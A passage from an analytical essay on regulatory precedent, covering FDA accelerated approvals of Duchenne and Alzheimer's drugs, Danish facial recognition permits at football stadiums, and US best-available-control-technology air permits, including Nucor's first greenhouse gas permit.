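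The company still needs substantial evidence that its drug changes the surrogate. The link between the surrogate and the benefit can rest on weaker evidence, such as knowledge of how the disease works. No regulation defines "reasonably likely" or sets a minimum effect size. The 2012 statute encourages the FDA to be flexible but leaves the standard of evidence unchanged, so both sides in a dispute can cite it.

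### A very small rise in dystrophin

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about one boy in 3,600. A fault in one gene leaves the muscles of boys with the disease with almost no dystrophin, a protein that cushions muscle cells against the strain of contracting. The boys lose the ability to walk and usually die between their teens and their thirties. Eteplirsen, made by the US company Sarepta Therapeutics, makes cells skip a section of the gene called exon 51, so they can read the rest and make a shortened form of dystrophin. It suits about 13% of patients, or between 600 and 1,300 people in the US.

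In *Summary Review*, Borio (2016), then the FDA's acting chief scientist, gives a detailed account of the agency's internal dispute over the drug. Sarepta based its application mainly on a trial in 12 boys. A 2013 article reported a large increase in dystrophin, but FDA reviewers found the measurements unreliable. The most striking figures came from counting muscle fibres that contained any dystrophin, however little. After 180 weeks of treatment, 17.4% of fibres contained some dystrophin, but the average amount was only 0.93% of normal. The drug had also failed to improve the distance the boys could walk in six minutes.

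An advisory committee of outside experts met in April 2016, and more than 50 members of the public registered to speak. The committee voted 7–6 against accelerated approval. Three of the six votes in favour came from the consumer representative and the two patient representatives. The committee also voted 7–3, with three abstentions, that the clinical results were not substantial evidence that the drug worked.

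The FDA then asked for dystrophin measurements from a second trial. It told Sarepta by letter to expect approval within four business days if the measurements showed a "meaningful increase". Twelve boys had usable samples from before treatment and after 48 weeks. Their average dystrophin rose from 0.16% of normal to 0.44%. Six gained less than a tenth of a percentage point, and two accounted for nearly two-thirds of the total gain.

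Everyone involved accepted that this rise was real but disagreed about whether it was big enough to matter. Ellis Unger, whose office had authority over the application, wanted to refuse it. Specialists had proposed that patients would need about 10% of normal dystrophin for a measurable benefit. Unger argued that such a small rise in a structural protein could hardly protect a muscle, and compared it to clearing 1/32 of an inch from ten inches of snow. He also thought the dose was too low, and suggested comparing it with a higher one in the trial already under way.

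Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, found no evidence in the published research that dystrophin must reach a minimum level to be useful. She cited boys whose mutations let them make traces of it naturally and who walked for about two years longer than others. She argued that even six more months of walking would be a benefit, and that patients are harmed when the FDA refuses a drug that works. She also found that the boys with more dystrophin in the 12-boy trial had declined more slowly on a scale of everyday movements. Unger considered that correlation poor, which is unsurprising with so few boys.

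According to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*, a trade press report on the internal emails, Borio objected that not knowing the minimum effective amount doesn't make every increase reasonably likely to help. The objection is sound, but the vague test didn't require Woodcock to identify an amount that would be too small, and she had the authority to decide.

Unger appealed. The review board that Borio chaired found that Woodcock had considered the evidence and given him a hearing, but it was troubled by how early she had pushed for approval, telling the reviewers of her intention before she had seen even their draft reports. The board urged the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, to examine the science himself or appoint an expert panel, and Borio added that she thought the data did not support approval. Califf deferred to Woodcock, and the FDA approved eteplirsen on 19 September 2016.

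Woodcock had also thought about the drugs that would come next. She told the board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" and that without an approval it could not afford to keep studying eteplirsen and the similar drugs it was developing. Califf accepted her assurance that she had based her decision on science, but she evidently saw the first approval as a way to keep later applications coming.

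### A "unique situation"

The officials argued openly about precedent before approving the drug. In July 2016 Unger warned Woodcock that her decision could determine "where the bar should be set" for other surrogates. In his appeal he asked whether any statistically significant change would now be too small to support approval. He predicted that companies developing drugs for rare diseases would run small trials without a control group, because a proper trial might fail and would no longer be necessary.

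Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval After Eteplirsen* reports that Califf replied that this "unique situation" would not set a general precedent, because the law requires the FDA to judge each application on its merits. Unger answered with a list of ten other rare neurological diseases and asked how Duchenne differed from them. John Jenkins, who ran the FDA's office of new drugs and had sided with Unger, also publicly rejected the idea that other drugs would win approval in a similar way, according to CQ Roll Call.

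Woodcock reassured colleagues in several meetings that it would not happen again, according to an unnamed regulatory expert cited in Endpoints News' *The power of precedent*. She reportedly promised that Sarepta's next Duchenne drug would need results from a measure like the six-minute walk test, which would also show whether small rises in dystrophin predicted any benefit to patients.

Woodcock's written reasons made that promise hard to keep. She justified the flexibility on the grounds that the disease was fatal, that it affected children, that no other treatment existed and that the drug suited a small part of an already small group of patients. All four reasons applied equally to boys who needed a drug for exon 45 or exon 53. As Schauer would have expected, they covered the next three applicants almost exactly, and Sarepta could quote them even if Califf declared the case unique.

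### Three more drugs on the same surrogate

About 18 months after the 2016 approval, the FDA let Sarepta seek accelerated approval for a follow-on drug, golodirsen, which skips exon 53. Pink Sheet's *The Eteplirsen Precedent* concluded that the 2016 decision had set a precedent after all, and that the difficulty was now defining it.

The neurology reviewers, whose team had unanimously opposed eteplirsen, recommended approving golodirsen. Unger's office overruled them and refused the drug in August 2019. BioSpace's *FDA Publishes Initial Rejection Letter of Sarepta’s Vyondys 53 for DMD* reports that Sarepta's chief executive told investors the FDA was worried about infections and possible kidney damage, but that the FDA also questioned in its refusal letter whether the drug worked. Unger objected to using the same unproven surrogate again, according to Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys,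 US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*.

Sarepta appealed to Peter Stein, who by then ran the office of new drugs. He granted the appeal in November, concluding that benefits were reasonably likely given the effects of low levels of dystrophin compared with none. Woodcock had made a similar argument in 2016. Stein also criticised Sarepta for being late with the trial meant to confirm that eteplirsen worked. RAPS reports that he asked the company for a written commitment to withdraw golodirsen if its own confirmatory trial found no benefit. The FDA approved golodirsen in December 2019.

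The FDA approved viltolarsen, from the Japanese company Nippon Shinyaku, in August 2020 and Sarepta's casimersen in February 2021. Viltolarsen skips exon 53, as golodirsen does. Golodirsen did not prevent its approval, because the FDA does not count a drug with an unconfirmed benefit as an available treatment. The table uses figures from the drugs' US labels.

| Drug | Approved | Boys with dystrophin results | Average dystrophin before treatment (% of normal) | Average after treatment (% of normal) |
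|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eteplirsen (exon 51) | September 2016 | 12 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Golodirsen (exon 53) | December 2019 | 25 | 0.10 | 1.02 |
| Viltolarsen (exon 53) | August 2020 | 8 at the approved dose | 0.6 | 5.9 |
| Casimersen (exon 45) | February 2021 | 27, plus 16 on placebo | 0.93 | 1.74 |

The evidence did not get weaker with each approval. Eteplirsen produced the smallest rise in dystrophin of the four drugs, and casimersen was the only one whose dystrophin results came from a comparison with placebo. In that trial the placebo group's average also rose, by 0.22 points, so the drug's effect was about 0.6 points. Boys in the casimersen trial had more dystrophin before treatment than boys in the eteplirsen trial had after 48 weeks of treatment. Comparisons between trials are rough, though, because laboratories measure such low levels inconsistently.

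Like the first drug, the three later ones won approval on a rise in dystrophin, without proof that boys walked or lived longer. In announcing each one, the FDA concluded that the rise was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Stein's request for a commitment to withdraw made the conditions slightly stricter. The approvals stayed narrow because each drug suits only boys with particular mutations.

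Careful officials might have reached the same decisions without any precedent. Golodirsen raised dystrophin about three times as much as eteplirsen had, which could explain why the neurology reviewers changed their minds. But they had earlier refused to accept dystrophin levels far below 10% of normal on biological grounds that had not changed and still had not been tested directly. Results from Sarepta's trial to confirm that eteplirsen worked were not due until 2021. The FDA approved the later drugs on the same kind of evidence before those results were in, which counts as copying its earlier decision under the test from the model of waiting.

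The financial rewards encouraged more applications. Sarepta's share price rose by more than 80% on the day of the first approval, according to RAPS. Eteplirsen and golodirsen each earned the company a priority review voucher, which entitles its holder to a faster review of another drug and can be sold. Investors paid more for the shares, and buyers paid for the vouchers, long before anyone knew whether the drugs helped.

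The influence also spread beyond exon-skipping drugs. In 2023 the FDA approved a gene therapy for children with Duchenne aged four and five who could walk, and in 2024 it widened the approval to everyone aged four and over with a confirmed mutation, including people in wheelchairs. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, reports that scientific reviews by FDA staff did not support either decision. An FDA director had again overruled the staff. The gene therapy's approval widened much faster than those of the exon-skipping drugs, although a large trial of the therapy had missed its main goal in 2023.

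In testimony to the US Senate, Ramachandran (2025) explained that companies elsewhere treat the FDA's reasoning in such decisions as a precedent for how to design a trial and how much evidence they need. It is harder to establish whether Unger's ten other diseases have followed the same path, since a small trial of a rare disease might have looked the same without eteplirsen.

### The confirmatory trial

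ESSENCE, Sarepta's trial to confirm that golodirsen and casimersen work, took nine years. It randomly assigned about 228 boys aged 6 to 13 to a drug or placebo in a 2:1 ratio and compared them after 96 weeks. Casimersen's dystrophin results had come from an early analysis of boys in the same trial.

Sarepta announced in November 2025 that ESSENCE had missed its main goal. On a four-step climb, boys on the drugs were 0.06 steps per second faster than boys on placebo, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.309), according to NeurologyLive's *FDA Accepts Sarepta's sNDAs for Casimersen and Golodirsen for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy* (2026). The drugs also did not significantly improve the six-minute walk or the speed over ten metres. Dystrophin, the surrogate, did rise significantly, by an average of 0.69 percentage points. The trial repeated the effect on the surrogate but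 did not show the benefit that the surrogate was supposed to predict.

The drugs may still work. By a rough calculation from the reported p-value, the result is compatible with anything from a slight loss of climbing speed to a gain of nearly 0.18 steps per second. A trial would need about 1,700 boys to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.06 steps per second. Sarepta reports having treated about 1,800 patients worldwide across its three exon-skipping drugs. A trial that large is unlikely, so if the benefit is this small, a conventional trial will probably never confirm it.

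Sarepta blamed the pandemic for some of the missed doses. One later analysis excluded 57 boys and gave a p-value of 0.09, which the company argued was impressive for a smaller group. Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs* also notes that Sarepta changed the main measure from the six-minute walk to climbing steps less than a year before the result. Excluding patients after seeing the results makes it easier to find a favourable one, so the 0.09 deserves less weight than the 0.309.

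The failure also did not clearly trigger the commitment that Stein had requested. The commitment would apply only if "no relevant analyses" found sufficient evidence of a benefit, and Sarepta had an analysis that it considered relevant. The company applied to turn both accelerated approvals into full ones, citing the trial and years of records from patients already taking the drugs. The FDA accepted the applications for review in June 2026 and set a target decision date of 28 February 2027. Both drugs kept their accelerated approvals in the meantime. Viltolarsen's confirmatory trial had missed its main goal in 2024.

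The approvals all assume that a little more dystrophin helps, so these failures count against every drug in the family. The FDA could respond by asking future applicants for clinical results. If it instead grants full approval based on the later analyses, the first decision will have influenced the standard for proving a benefit as well as for predicting one.

### Why the Alzheimer's drugs turned out differently

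One family of drugs cannot show whether a first approval based on weak evidence usually leads to others like it. Counting approvals across many diseases would not easily show this either. When a disease has few patients, the first company and the later ones all have to run small trials, so their evidence would look alike even if no company copied another. A more useful comparison is with a disease that has many patients and an equally disputed first approval.

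Aducanumab, from the US company Biogen, removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because an early analysis predicted they would fail. Fuller data later suggested that a high dose had slowed mental decline in one trial but not in the other. An advisory committee rejected the evidence in November 2020. Pink Sheet reported that support then grew inside the FDA for accelerated approval instead. In June 2021 the agency approved the drug because it reduced amyloid.

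The FDA did reuse this surrogate. In January 2023 it gave accelerated approval to lecanemab, from Eisai and Biogen, because that drug also removed amyloid. In the same month it refused accelerated approval to Eli Lilly's donanemab because too few patients had taken the drug for at least a year. The first approval made amyloid removal an acceptable surrogate, but the FDA still decided how much evidence to require.

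Both companies then produced the clear trial evidence of slowed decline that aducanumab had lacked. In a trial of 1,795 people, lecanemab slowed decline on a scale of memory and daily functioning by 27% over 18 months. The difference was 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, and doctors disagree about whether patients would notice it. Lecanemab received full approval in July 2023. Donanemab received it a year later, after also slowing decline in a trial of 1,736 people. Biogen gave up aducanumab in 2024 without finishing the drug's confirmatory trial.

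Timing may be the main reason for the difference. The lecanemab trial began in 2019 and the donanemab trial in 2020, before the FDA accepted amyloid reduction as evidence. Eisai and Lilly had planned for a stricter standard and had already paid for much of the work. Like EyeArt's makers, they did not rely on the first approval to decide what evidence to collect. Sarepta had planned ESSENCE but not started it when the FDA approved eteplirsen, and it could win approval for both drugs in that trial before the trial ended.

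Millions of people have early Alzheimer's disease, so a company can recruit 1,800 of them for a trial in about two years. A trial that size can detect a modest effect. Rare diseases seldom have enough patients for one, which partly explains the FDA's flexibility in approving drugs for them.

Competition probably also pushed Lilly and Eisai to seek clinical proof. They were racing for a very large market, and a drug proven to slow decline would beat one that only removed amyloid. Duchenne had less competition, since three of the four exon-skipping drugs belong to Sarepta and most of them serve different patients. But competition alone was evidently not enough, because golodirsen and viltolarsen compete for the same boys and neither company had clinical proof when it won approval.

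The biggest difference between the Alzheimer's and Duchenne drugs after approval was who paid for them. Most Americans with Alzheimer's have Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. In April 2022 Medicare decided to pay for amyloid antibodies with accelerated approval only for patients in approved randomised trials. It would pay for those with full approval much more widely, provided that doctors entered patients in a registry. Aducanumab barely sold, and any later drug shown only to reduce amyloid would have faced the same limit. Many boys with Duchenne rely on Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, which generally has to cover approved drugs, whether their approval is accelerated or full. The FDA accepted a surrogate for both diseases, but only the main insurer for Alzheimer's patients held back most of the money until a company had shown that patients benefited.

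## Data protection: facial recognition at Danish football grounds

The Danish data protection authority allowed Brøndby IF to scan its fans' faces in 2019. It has since decided at least three more applications to use facial recognition in football, all under the phrase "substantial public interest". Medicare withheld payment until a drug company had proved that patients benefited, but no insurer makes a similar check after a data protection permit is granted, so whatever the authority accepts goes straight into use.

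### Permission under section 7(4)

Section 7(4) of the Danish Data Protection Act brings the GDPR's public interest exception into Danish law. Private bodies need permission from the data protection authority, Datatilsynet, before they process sensitive data on this ground, but public authorities do not. Datatilsynet may attach conditions to its permission. Nobody needs permission where another statute already supplies the legal basis (Høffner and Bremer, 2026). Their master's thesis in law from Aalborg University, *Retten til privatliv i en biometrisk overvåget verden*, follows the football decisions one by one.

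Facial recognition counted as processing of sensitive data in Denmark only once the GDPR took effect in 2018. DLA Piper, the law firm that prepared Brøndby's application and impact assessment, says this is why the club's permit was the first of its kind.

### Brøndby's first permit

About 14,000 people attended an average match at Brøndby in 2019, and the ban list held up to 100 names, according to Biometric Update's *Danish football stadium deploys Panasonic facial recognition to improve fan safety*. The club therefore scanned at least 140 people for each person it was looking for. Checking 14,000 faces against 100 names takes 1.4 million comparisons. If the software wrongly matched two different faces once in 100,000 comparisons, it would flag about 14 fans who weren't banned at an average match.

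The authority granted the permit on 24 May 2019, after putting the case to the Data Council, a board attached to it. Datatilsynet's *Tilladelse til behandling af biometriske data ved brug af automatisk ansigtsgenkendelse* (2019) sets nine conditions:

1. The club may use the system at international matches, UEFA matches and matches involving teams from the top three Danish divisions, all at Brøndby Stadium.
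2. It must impose bans on objective grounds and in proportion to the breach of its own or the league's rules.
3. It may not store data on faces that match nobody on its internal ban list.
4. It must delete data on faces that do match immediately after each game.
5. It must inform spectators, with signs or in some equally clear way.
6. It must encrypt the data in transit and in storage.
7. It must keep the cameras on a separate network that the internet cannot reach.
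8. It must authorise the staff who use the software, log their manual searches and require two-factor login.
9. It must tell the authority about changes to anything covered by the application.

The permit's conditions set no minimum accuracy and do not require the club to report how many people the system stops or how often it is wrong. The permit runs until further notice, and the authority can revise the conditions, but it set up no regular source of information that might prompt a revision.

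The authority also gave almost no reasons for its decision. It cited the relevant provisions, noted that it had consulted the Data Council and listed the conditions. It did not explain why order at a football ground is a substantial public interest, or why stewards with photographs would not be enough. Høffner and Bremer also criticise the lack of reasoning on necessity, though they allow that officials may have discussed it internally.

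Schauer advised deciding first cases narrowly and giving narrow reasons or none. The authority came close to following this advice when it issued a permit for one club at one ground and made no general statement about what the phrase means. On Schauer's account, the permit should have had little influence on later decisions.

### Away matches and camera images

DLA Piper wrote to the authority again on 30 November 2022 with two requests from Brøndby. One was to use portable cameras at away matches. The club reported that banned fans were getting into other grounds and had been violent there too. It argued that, because of where away fans stand and how they buy tickets, the system would scan only people it already scanned at home matches.

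On 9 June 2023, the Danish data protection authority, Datatilsynet, agreed that Brøndby IF could use facial recognition at away matches, although the first condition of the club's 2019 permit had confined the system to Brøndby Stadium. The main argument in Datatilsynet's *Brøndby IF har fået lov til udvidet brug af ansigtsgenkendelse* (2023) is that the circumstances that justified the 2019 permit must also be taken to apply to away matches, but the permit does not set out those circumstances. The authority added that the cameras would scan few home supporters or none, and concluded that Brøndby could use them elsewhere "within the framework" of the 2019 permit.

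The other request changed the system's purpose. In 2019 the club had wanted to turn away people it had already banned. Stewards often cannot safely seize someone who breaks the rules in a packed stand, so Brøndby now also wanted to load surveillance camera pictures of such people into the system and catch them on their next visit. The software would then search for people the club could not name as well as those it had banned.

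The authority approved this too, and kept the nine conditions in force. It also warned that the Danish law on video surveillance generally requires crime prevention footage to be deleted within 30 days unless the owner needs it for a specific dispute. The authority thought it natural to treat a ban as such a dispute, so the club could keep a picture for longer if it notified the person shown and offered a copy. It found no exception to the duty to notify, which will be a problem when the club does not know who is in the picture.

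Brøndby's evidence for both requests was its own account, which described its experience with the system as generally good. The system had been running for almost four years by then, but the decision contains no figures on people stopped, false alarms or violence. In the model of waiting, a second approval counts as copying when it comes before the results of the first. Here the results existed, at least in the club's records, but the authority decided without citing any.

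The 2019 permit seems to have been easier to extend because the authority did not state its reasons. Had it cited, for example, the number of violent incidents at Brøndby Stadium, officials in 2023 would have had to explain why that reason covered a ground in another city. Schauer worried about reasons that apply too broadly, but a decision without reasons can apply just as broadly if later officials may assume that its grounds fit the case before them.

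### F.C. Copenhagen and the rest of the league

The next club was Brøndby's great rival, F.C. Copenhagen, which applied to the authority in April 2024 and received a permit that December for home and away matches. The league had banned visiting supporters from games between the two clubs after violence that included stone-throwing, according to Biometric Update's *FC Copenhagen will use facial recognition to stop violent football fans*. F.C. Copenhagen had invested in the technology in 2023 and 2024, before it had permission to use it, evidently because it expected to get a permit as Brøndby had.

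The permit came on the same terms as Brøndby's, according to Høffner and Bremer. Its terms may be wider in one respect, however. *Sports Law 2025* (Bruhn, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a duty to immediately delete any image that matches neither the club's internal ban list nor the police list, while Brøndby's 2019 conditions mention only the internal list.

In October 2024 Divisionsforeningen, the association of Danish league clubs, applied on behalf of every club in the top two divisions. The association's statement *Udebanefans til derbyer efter nytår* (June 2025) already lists facial recognition among the measures that would let away fans return to all matches in 2026. The authority did not decide until September 2025, when it approved all 12 clubs in the top division, the Superliga.

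| Decision | Scope | Safeguards | Evidence cited | Reliance on an earlier permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brøndby, May 2019 | Matches at Brøndby Stadium | Nine conditions on bans, deletion, notice and security | None in the permit | None existed |
| Brøndby, June 2023 | Adds away matches and surveillance images of rule-breakers | The same nine, plus physical security for portable equipment and notice to people whose pictures the club keeps | The club's own account, without figures | Explicit: the 2019 grounds also apply |
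| F.C. Copenhagen, December 2024 | Home and away matches, not other events | As for Brøndby | How many bans the club issues at each kind of event | Same terms as Brøndby |
| Superliga clubs, September 2025 | All 12 clubs, not the second tier | Permit ends if a club is relegated | Pending ban cases, rule breaches and crowd sizes | Followed the two clubs' permits, with reasons of its own |

By February 2026 eleven Superliga grounds were using the system, and the twelfth was waiting for its last permits. Divisionsforeningen's *Ansigtsgenkendelse implementeres på alle stadioner i 3F Superliga* (2026) describes the procedure. Cameras at the entrances compare each face with pictures of banned people. If nothing matches, the system deletes the biometric data within seconds. If there is a possible match, a steward looks at the person and decides whether to let them in. That manual check is the main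 protection for the 14 innocent fans in the earlier example, though they would still be stopped at the gate.

### The two refusals

The authority refused F.C. Copenhagen's request to also use the cameras at concerts and other events in its stadium. According to Høffner and Bremer, it required the club to prove that such a serious intrusion was necessary and compared facial recognition with milder measures. The club issued far fewer bans at these events, so the authority did not find the same disorder as at football matches. Because the owner, building and equipment were the same as for football, the refusal is the clearest sign that officials were still applying the test.

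The authority also refused permission to clubs in the second tier, called the 1st Division. It found that facial recognition there was not "necessary for reasons of substantial public interest" (translated from the Danish quoted in Viaplay's *Superligaklubber får grønt lys til ansigtsgenkendelse*). The division had fewer ban cases and breaches and smaller crowds, and its clubs could keep order by less intrusive means. A relegated Superliga club loses its permission for the same reason.

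Almost everything the public knows about how the authority interprets the phrase comes from these two refusals and the approvals issued with them. In 2019 and 2023 the authority had only granted approvals. Once it had to distinguish football from concerts and one division from another, it needed a criterion and chose the number of bans. Similarly, in Hart's example of a park that bans vehicles, the keeper has to settle what "vehicle" means when someone brings a toy car, because a lorry is a clear case that does little to define the word.

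### How much the first permit explains

The scope of the permits grew at each step, from one ground to away matches, then to a second club, then to a whole division, while the conditions stayed nearly the same. If anything, the published evidence became more specific, since the authority cited nothing in 2019 and three measures of disorder in 2025. So the permits do not show a simple decline in standards.

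The 2023 extension is the best evidence that the first permit influenced later approvals, because the authority explicitly relied on that permit in its reasoning. F.C. Copenhagen's permit is more ambiguous evidence. The club's fans were as troublesome as Brøndby's, so careful officials might well have approved its application without any precedent. But they would have struggled to refuse it, because its rival Brøndby already used the system and the principle of equal treatment favoured approval.

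Precedent explains less about the league's application. If the authority had been following earlier permits out of habit, the simplest course would have been to approve both divisions, but it rejected one. However, it decided by division rather than by club, so a quiet Superliga club now has permission because the division as a whole has many bans, while a rowdy club one tier below does not have permission.

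AC Horsens, for example, was playing in the 1st Division when the authority refused to allow facial recognition in that division, and won promotion on 31 May 2026. Less than two months later, Horsens Folkeblad's *Ansigtsgenkendelse, tv-platforme og millioncheck på vej* (2026) listed facial recognition among the things coming to the club. The club had the same supporters as before, although promotion probably brought bigger crowds and more visiting fans.

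The distinction between the divisions is also less firm than it looks, because clubs produce much of the evidence themselves. A club decides whom to ban, so a 1st Division club that issues more bans strengthens its case. Cameras that recognise rule-breakers from pictures also lead to more bans, which then support the next application. The authority could avoid this by relying on incidents that the police record independently.

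### New law and the 2026/27 season

*Sports Law 2026* (Bruhn, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) describes the September 2025 decision as a general authorisation for the 2025/26 season. The clubs have entered the next season treating the technology as established. On the opening day, 24 July 2026, their directors published a joint article promising more bans and systematic use of every tool they have. B.T.'s *Superligaklubber vil af med utryghedsskabende fans* (2026) calls facial recognition a central element.

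Biometric Update's *Denmark mandates facial recognition to keep violent fans out of football* reports that in September 2025 the government announced a 14-point plan that would make the system mandatory at Superliga grounds. The same technology had needed special permission six years earlier. Parliament passed a "hooligan package" the winter after the announcement. Its legal affairs committee had received the text of both of the authority's Brøndby decisions in an earlier session. If a statute regulates the cameras in enough detail, section 7(4) and the authority's criterion will matter much less.

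The package lets clubs share information about bans across the country. Previously, a club could tell another club only on the day their teams met. The police can also add people to the lists. In central and western Jutland, they issued 16 bans totalling 36 years between March and early September 2026, according to Bold's *Politi melder ud* (2026).

Longer lists change what the permits allow in practice, without any new decision by the authority. If 12 clubs each had 100 names and pooled them, the software would compare every face with 1,200 others. At the error rate assumed earlier, a crowd of 14,000 would produce about 168 false alarms instead of 14. Good software may make far fewer errors, but the nine conditions limit neither the error rate nor the length of the list.

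### What the cameras have achieved

According to Viaplay, F.C. Copenhagen reported that in its first half-year the system identified 44 people who had broken the rules. This shows that the cameras find people, but not how many innocent fans they stopped or how many of the 44 a steward would have spotted anyway.

There is even less evidence on whether facial recognition reduces violence. B.T. reports that in spring 2026 football's disciplinary body ordered F.C. Copenhagen, Brøndby and AGF to start the new season with their most fervent fans' stands closed. Copenhagen and Brøndby had used facial recognition for longer than any other club in the league. The closures don't prove that the technology failed, since a camera at the gate cannot stop a fan with no ban from lighting a flare, and there might have been more trouble without it. But necessity is part of the legal test, and if the authority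 had asked for incident figures since 2019, it would now have seven seasons of them.

### Stricter answers to the same question

The stadium cameras are lawful only because the Danish authority found a substantial public interest in using them, and it did not explain that finding when it first made it. Høffner and Bremer describe a case in which FysioDanmark, a fitness centre, used a camera at its door to recognise customers who had consented. The camera was always on, so it also scanned customers who had refused. The authority held that this was an unjustified intrusion, however brief the scan and whether or not it found a match. Without the public interest finding, every football fan without a ban would be in the same position as the customers who refused.

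Public bodies have also had to point to more specific legislation. The authority rejected this ground for an AI tool used in rehabilitation because neither the social services act nor its preparatory documents dealt sufficiently with sensitive data. In September 2025 it accepted a system that helps officials assess students' applications for disability support, relying on specific rules about student grants. Two months later, according to Goldschmieding (2026) in *Nyt om persondataret i Danmark*, it recommended that Parliament pass a law regulating police use of facial recognition.

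The football permits rest on section 7(4) alone, as far as the published decisions show. Høffner and Bremer doubt that such a general clause is clear and precise enough for EU law, and they find nothing in the Danish act on safety at sports events that expressly allows biometric scanning. One answer is that private bodies, unlike public ones, need a permit, so the permit and its conditions supply the safeguards that a detailed statute otherwise would. The EU's highest court has not ruled on this. The lenient reading of 2019 seems to have stayed within football, and officials did not apply it to schemes where they expected Parliament to have legislated.

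Spain's regulator, the AEPD, considered facial recognition at stadium entrances under the same GDPR article and refused to allow it. The state commission against violence, racism, xenophobia and intolerance in sport had asked to use it to prevent violence and hate crimes. Spanish law allowed identity checks at high-risk matches but did not mention biometrics. The AEPD held that the law itself must specify the substantial public interest and when the intrusion may happen, and must provide safeguards. Because the Spanish law fell short of this, the AEPD did not consider the questions about bans and crowds that decided the Danish cases.

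The two regulators applied the same words to the same technology and reached opposite results, which fits the idea that an early decision shapes a country's later ones. Differences in national law could also explain the opposite results. Denmark's Parliament had given its data protection authority a general power to issue permits, whereas the AEPD was looking for a legal basis in a statute on sport.

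### Workload and a French alternative

The Danish authority's decisions did not get quicker, though copying an earlier decision ought to save time. It took 191 days to decide Brøndby's second application, about eight months for F.C. Copenhagen's and about eleven for the league's. These periods include time spent waiting in a queue, so they are a poor measure of hours worked. The league's application is also harder to compare because it covered two divisions.

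The authority's queue was certainly long. Goldschmieding's review lists five rulings or opinions between 30 September and 23 October 2025, on matters including speed checks on a bridge and a streaming service's login page. In the same weeks the authority issued extra guidance because so many people had written to it about one EU court judgment. Its position is common in Europe. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights reported in 2024 that data protection authorities across the Union were short of resources and that complaints crowded out their other work.

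Collective applications are an obvious response, and the league's application spared the authority more than 20 separate cases. The drawback is that the authority's published reasons concern the division as a whole, and a club that hardly needs the cameras never has to justify using them.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, used to authorise hospitals' health research databases one at a time. In 2021, with that experience behind it, it published a reference standard covering matters such as permitted purposes, retention periods and security. A hospital that meets every requirement now declares that it complies and needs no individual authorisation, while one that departs from the standard must still apply. Early approvals still shape later ones, but through a text on which the CNIL consulted the public and which it can amend for everyone at once. A Danish 1st Division club that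 wants to know how many bans would justify facial recognition cameras has no such text, and the reasons that Høffner and Bremer report contain no number.

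## Environmental permits: best available technology and overriding public interest

American air pollution offices publish the kind of numbers that the Danish clubs lack. A company that wants to build a large factory or power station in a part of the US with clean air first needs a permit, which must require the "best available control technology" for each regulated pollutant. The Clean Air Act does not name the technology, so a permit office, usually a state agency, weighs energy use, environmental effects and cost for each plant and sets an emission limit. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) keeps a public database of these limits, the RACT/BACT/LAER Clearinghouse, where later applicants can see what earlier plants had to achieve.

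### Starting from the strictest option

Congress did not say how to find the best technology either. Most offices follow a "top-down" method that the EPA described in a 1990 manual. Michigan DEQ's *A Summary of the EPA Instructions For Conducting a BACT Analysis* sets out its five steps, which in plain terms are:

1. List every control technology that might work.
2. Strike out those that are technically infeasible.
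3. Rank the rest by how much pollution they remove.
4. Starting at the top, examine their cost, energy use and side effects.
5. Choose the most effective one that survives.

Suppose the clearinghouse lists three earlier boilers with limits of 40, 25 and 12 units of some pollutant. The office starts its review at 12. The applicant can get 25 only by showing that the method that achieved 12 would not work at its plant or would cost too much there. If a later boiler achieves 8, the office starts the next review at 8.

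This reverses the incentive in the 510(k) route for medical devices, where the maker picks the predicate. An air permit office starts from the strictest earlier permit, whatever the applicant prefers, so precedent should make the standard stricter over time. The standard can also go beyond earlier permits, because an office may consider a technology that has worked only in another industry.

Officials and applicants rely on the list. Connecticut DEEP, the state's environment department, asks applicants to cite references for their analysis and suggests the clearinghouse, the department's own database and other permits. LADCO, an association of Great Lakes states, trains permit staff partly by working through example decisions (*NOx Training Agenda*, 2025). A permit that departs from the list can also be sent back. EPA's Environmental Appeals Board (2000) returned a steel mill permit to Indiana,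 partly because the state had set only hourly limits for two pollutants, while fifteen similar mills had limits tied to the amount of steel they made.

Until 1998, the air district for greater Los Angeles (AQMD) published its past decisions as requirements for each type of equipment. AQMD's *BACT Guidelines* (2006) explains that the district worried readers could take these as definitive, so it switched to simply listing recent decisions by its own staff and others.

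This depends on somebody having already written a strict permit. When greenhouse gases entered the programme in January 2011, the clearinghouse had no useful information on them.

### The first greenhouse gas permit

The steel company Nucor wanted to build a plant in St. James Parish, Louisiana, that would use natural gas to remove oxygen from iron ore. The state regulator had hoped to finish the permit before new rules required permits to cover greenhouse gases, but it missed the date and issued the permit in late January 2011. The head of its air permits division told Inside Climate News that "greenhouse gas add-on control technology is essentially non-existent" (*Louisiana Issues Nation's First GHG Permits, but Questions Linger*).

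The permit limited the plant to 13 million British thermal units (BTU) of natural gas per tonne of iron and set no limit in tons of carbon dioxide. The EPA objected to both choices. It pointed out that Midrex, a supplier of the technology, had quoted 10.1 to 13.1 million BTU per tonne in 2006, so Louisiana's limit was close to the least efficient figure in that range.

*The Nucor Experience*, a presentation by Vince, one of the state's permit scientists, gives the regulator's replies. Nucor wanted iron with 3% carbon, which takes more gas to make and is twice the level in the older product on which the EPA's figure was based. The plant might stop and restart twice a week, and published figures leave out restarts. Those figures are also usually based on a way of measuring the energy in gas that gives results about 10% lower. These answers are reasonable, though the state also made a further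 allowance of about 10% for changes in ore and customers' orders. When the EPA asked again in March 2011, the state replied that this was the first plant to run under such a limit and that it would wait for operating data to see whether 13 was satisfactory.

The state also had to consider carbon capture, which means separating the carbon dioxide and storing it underground. Nucor's plant was an unusually good candidate because its process already separated a nearly pure stream of carbon dioxide, and a company called Denbury ran a carbon dioxide pipeline eight miles away across the Mississippi, or about 20 miles by a route that avoided the river. The regulator called the feasibility of connecting to the pipeline "at best, unknown". It also thought a permit should not force Nucor to do business with a single company whose prices no utility commission controlled.

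### The same number in Texas

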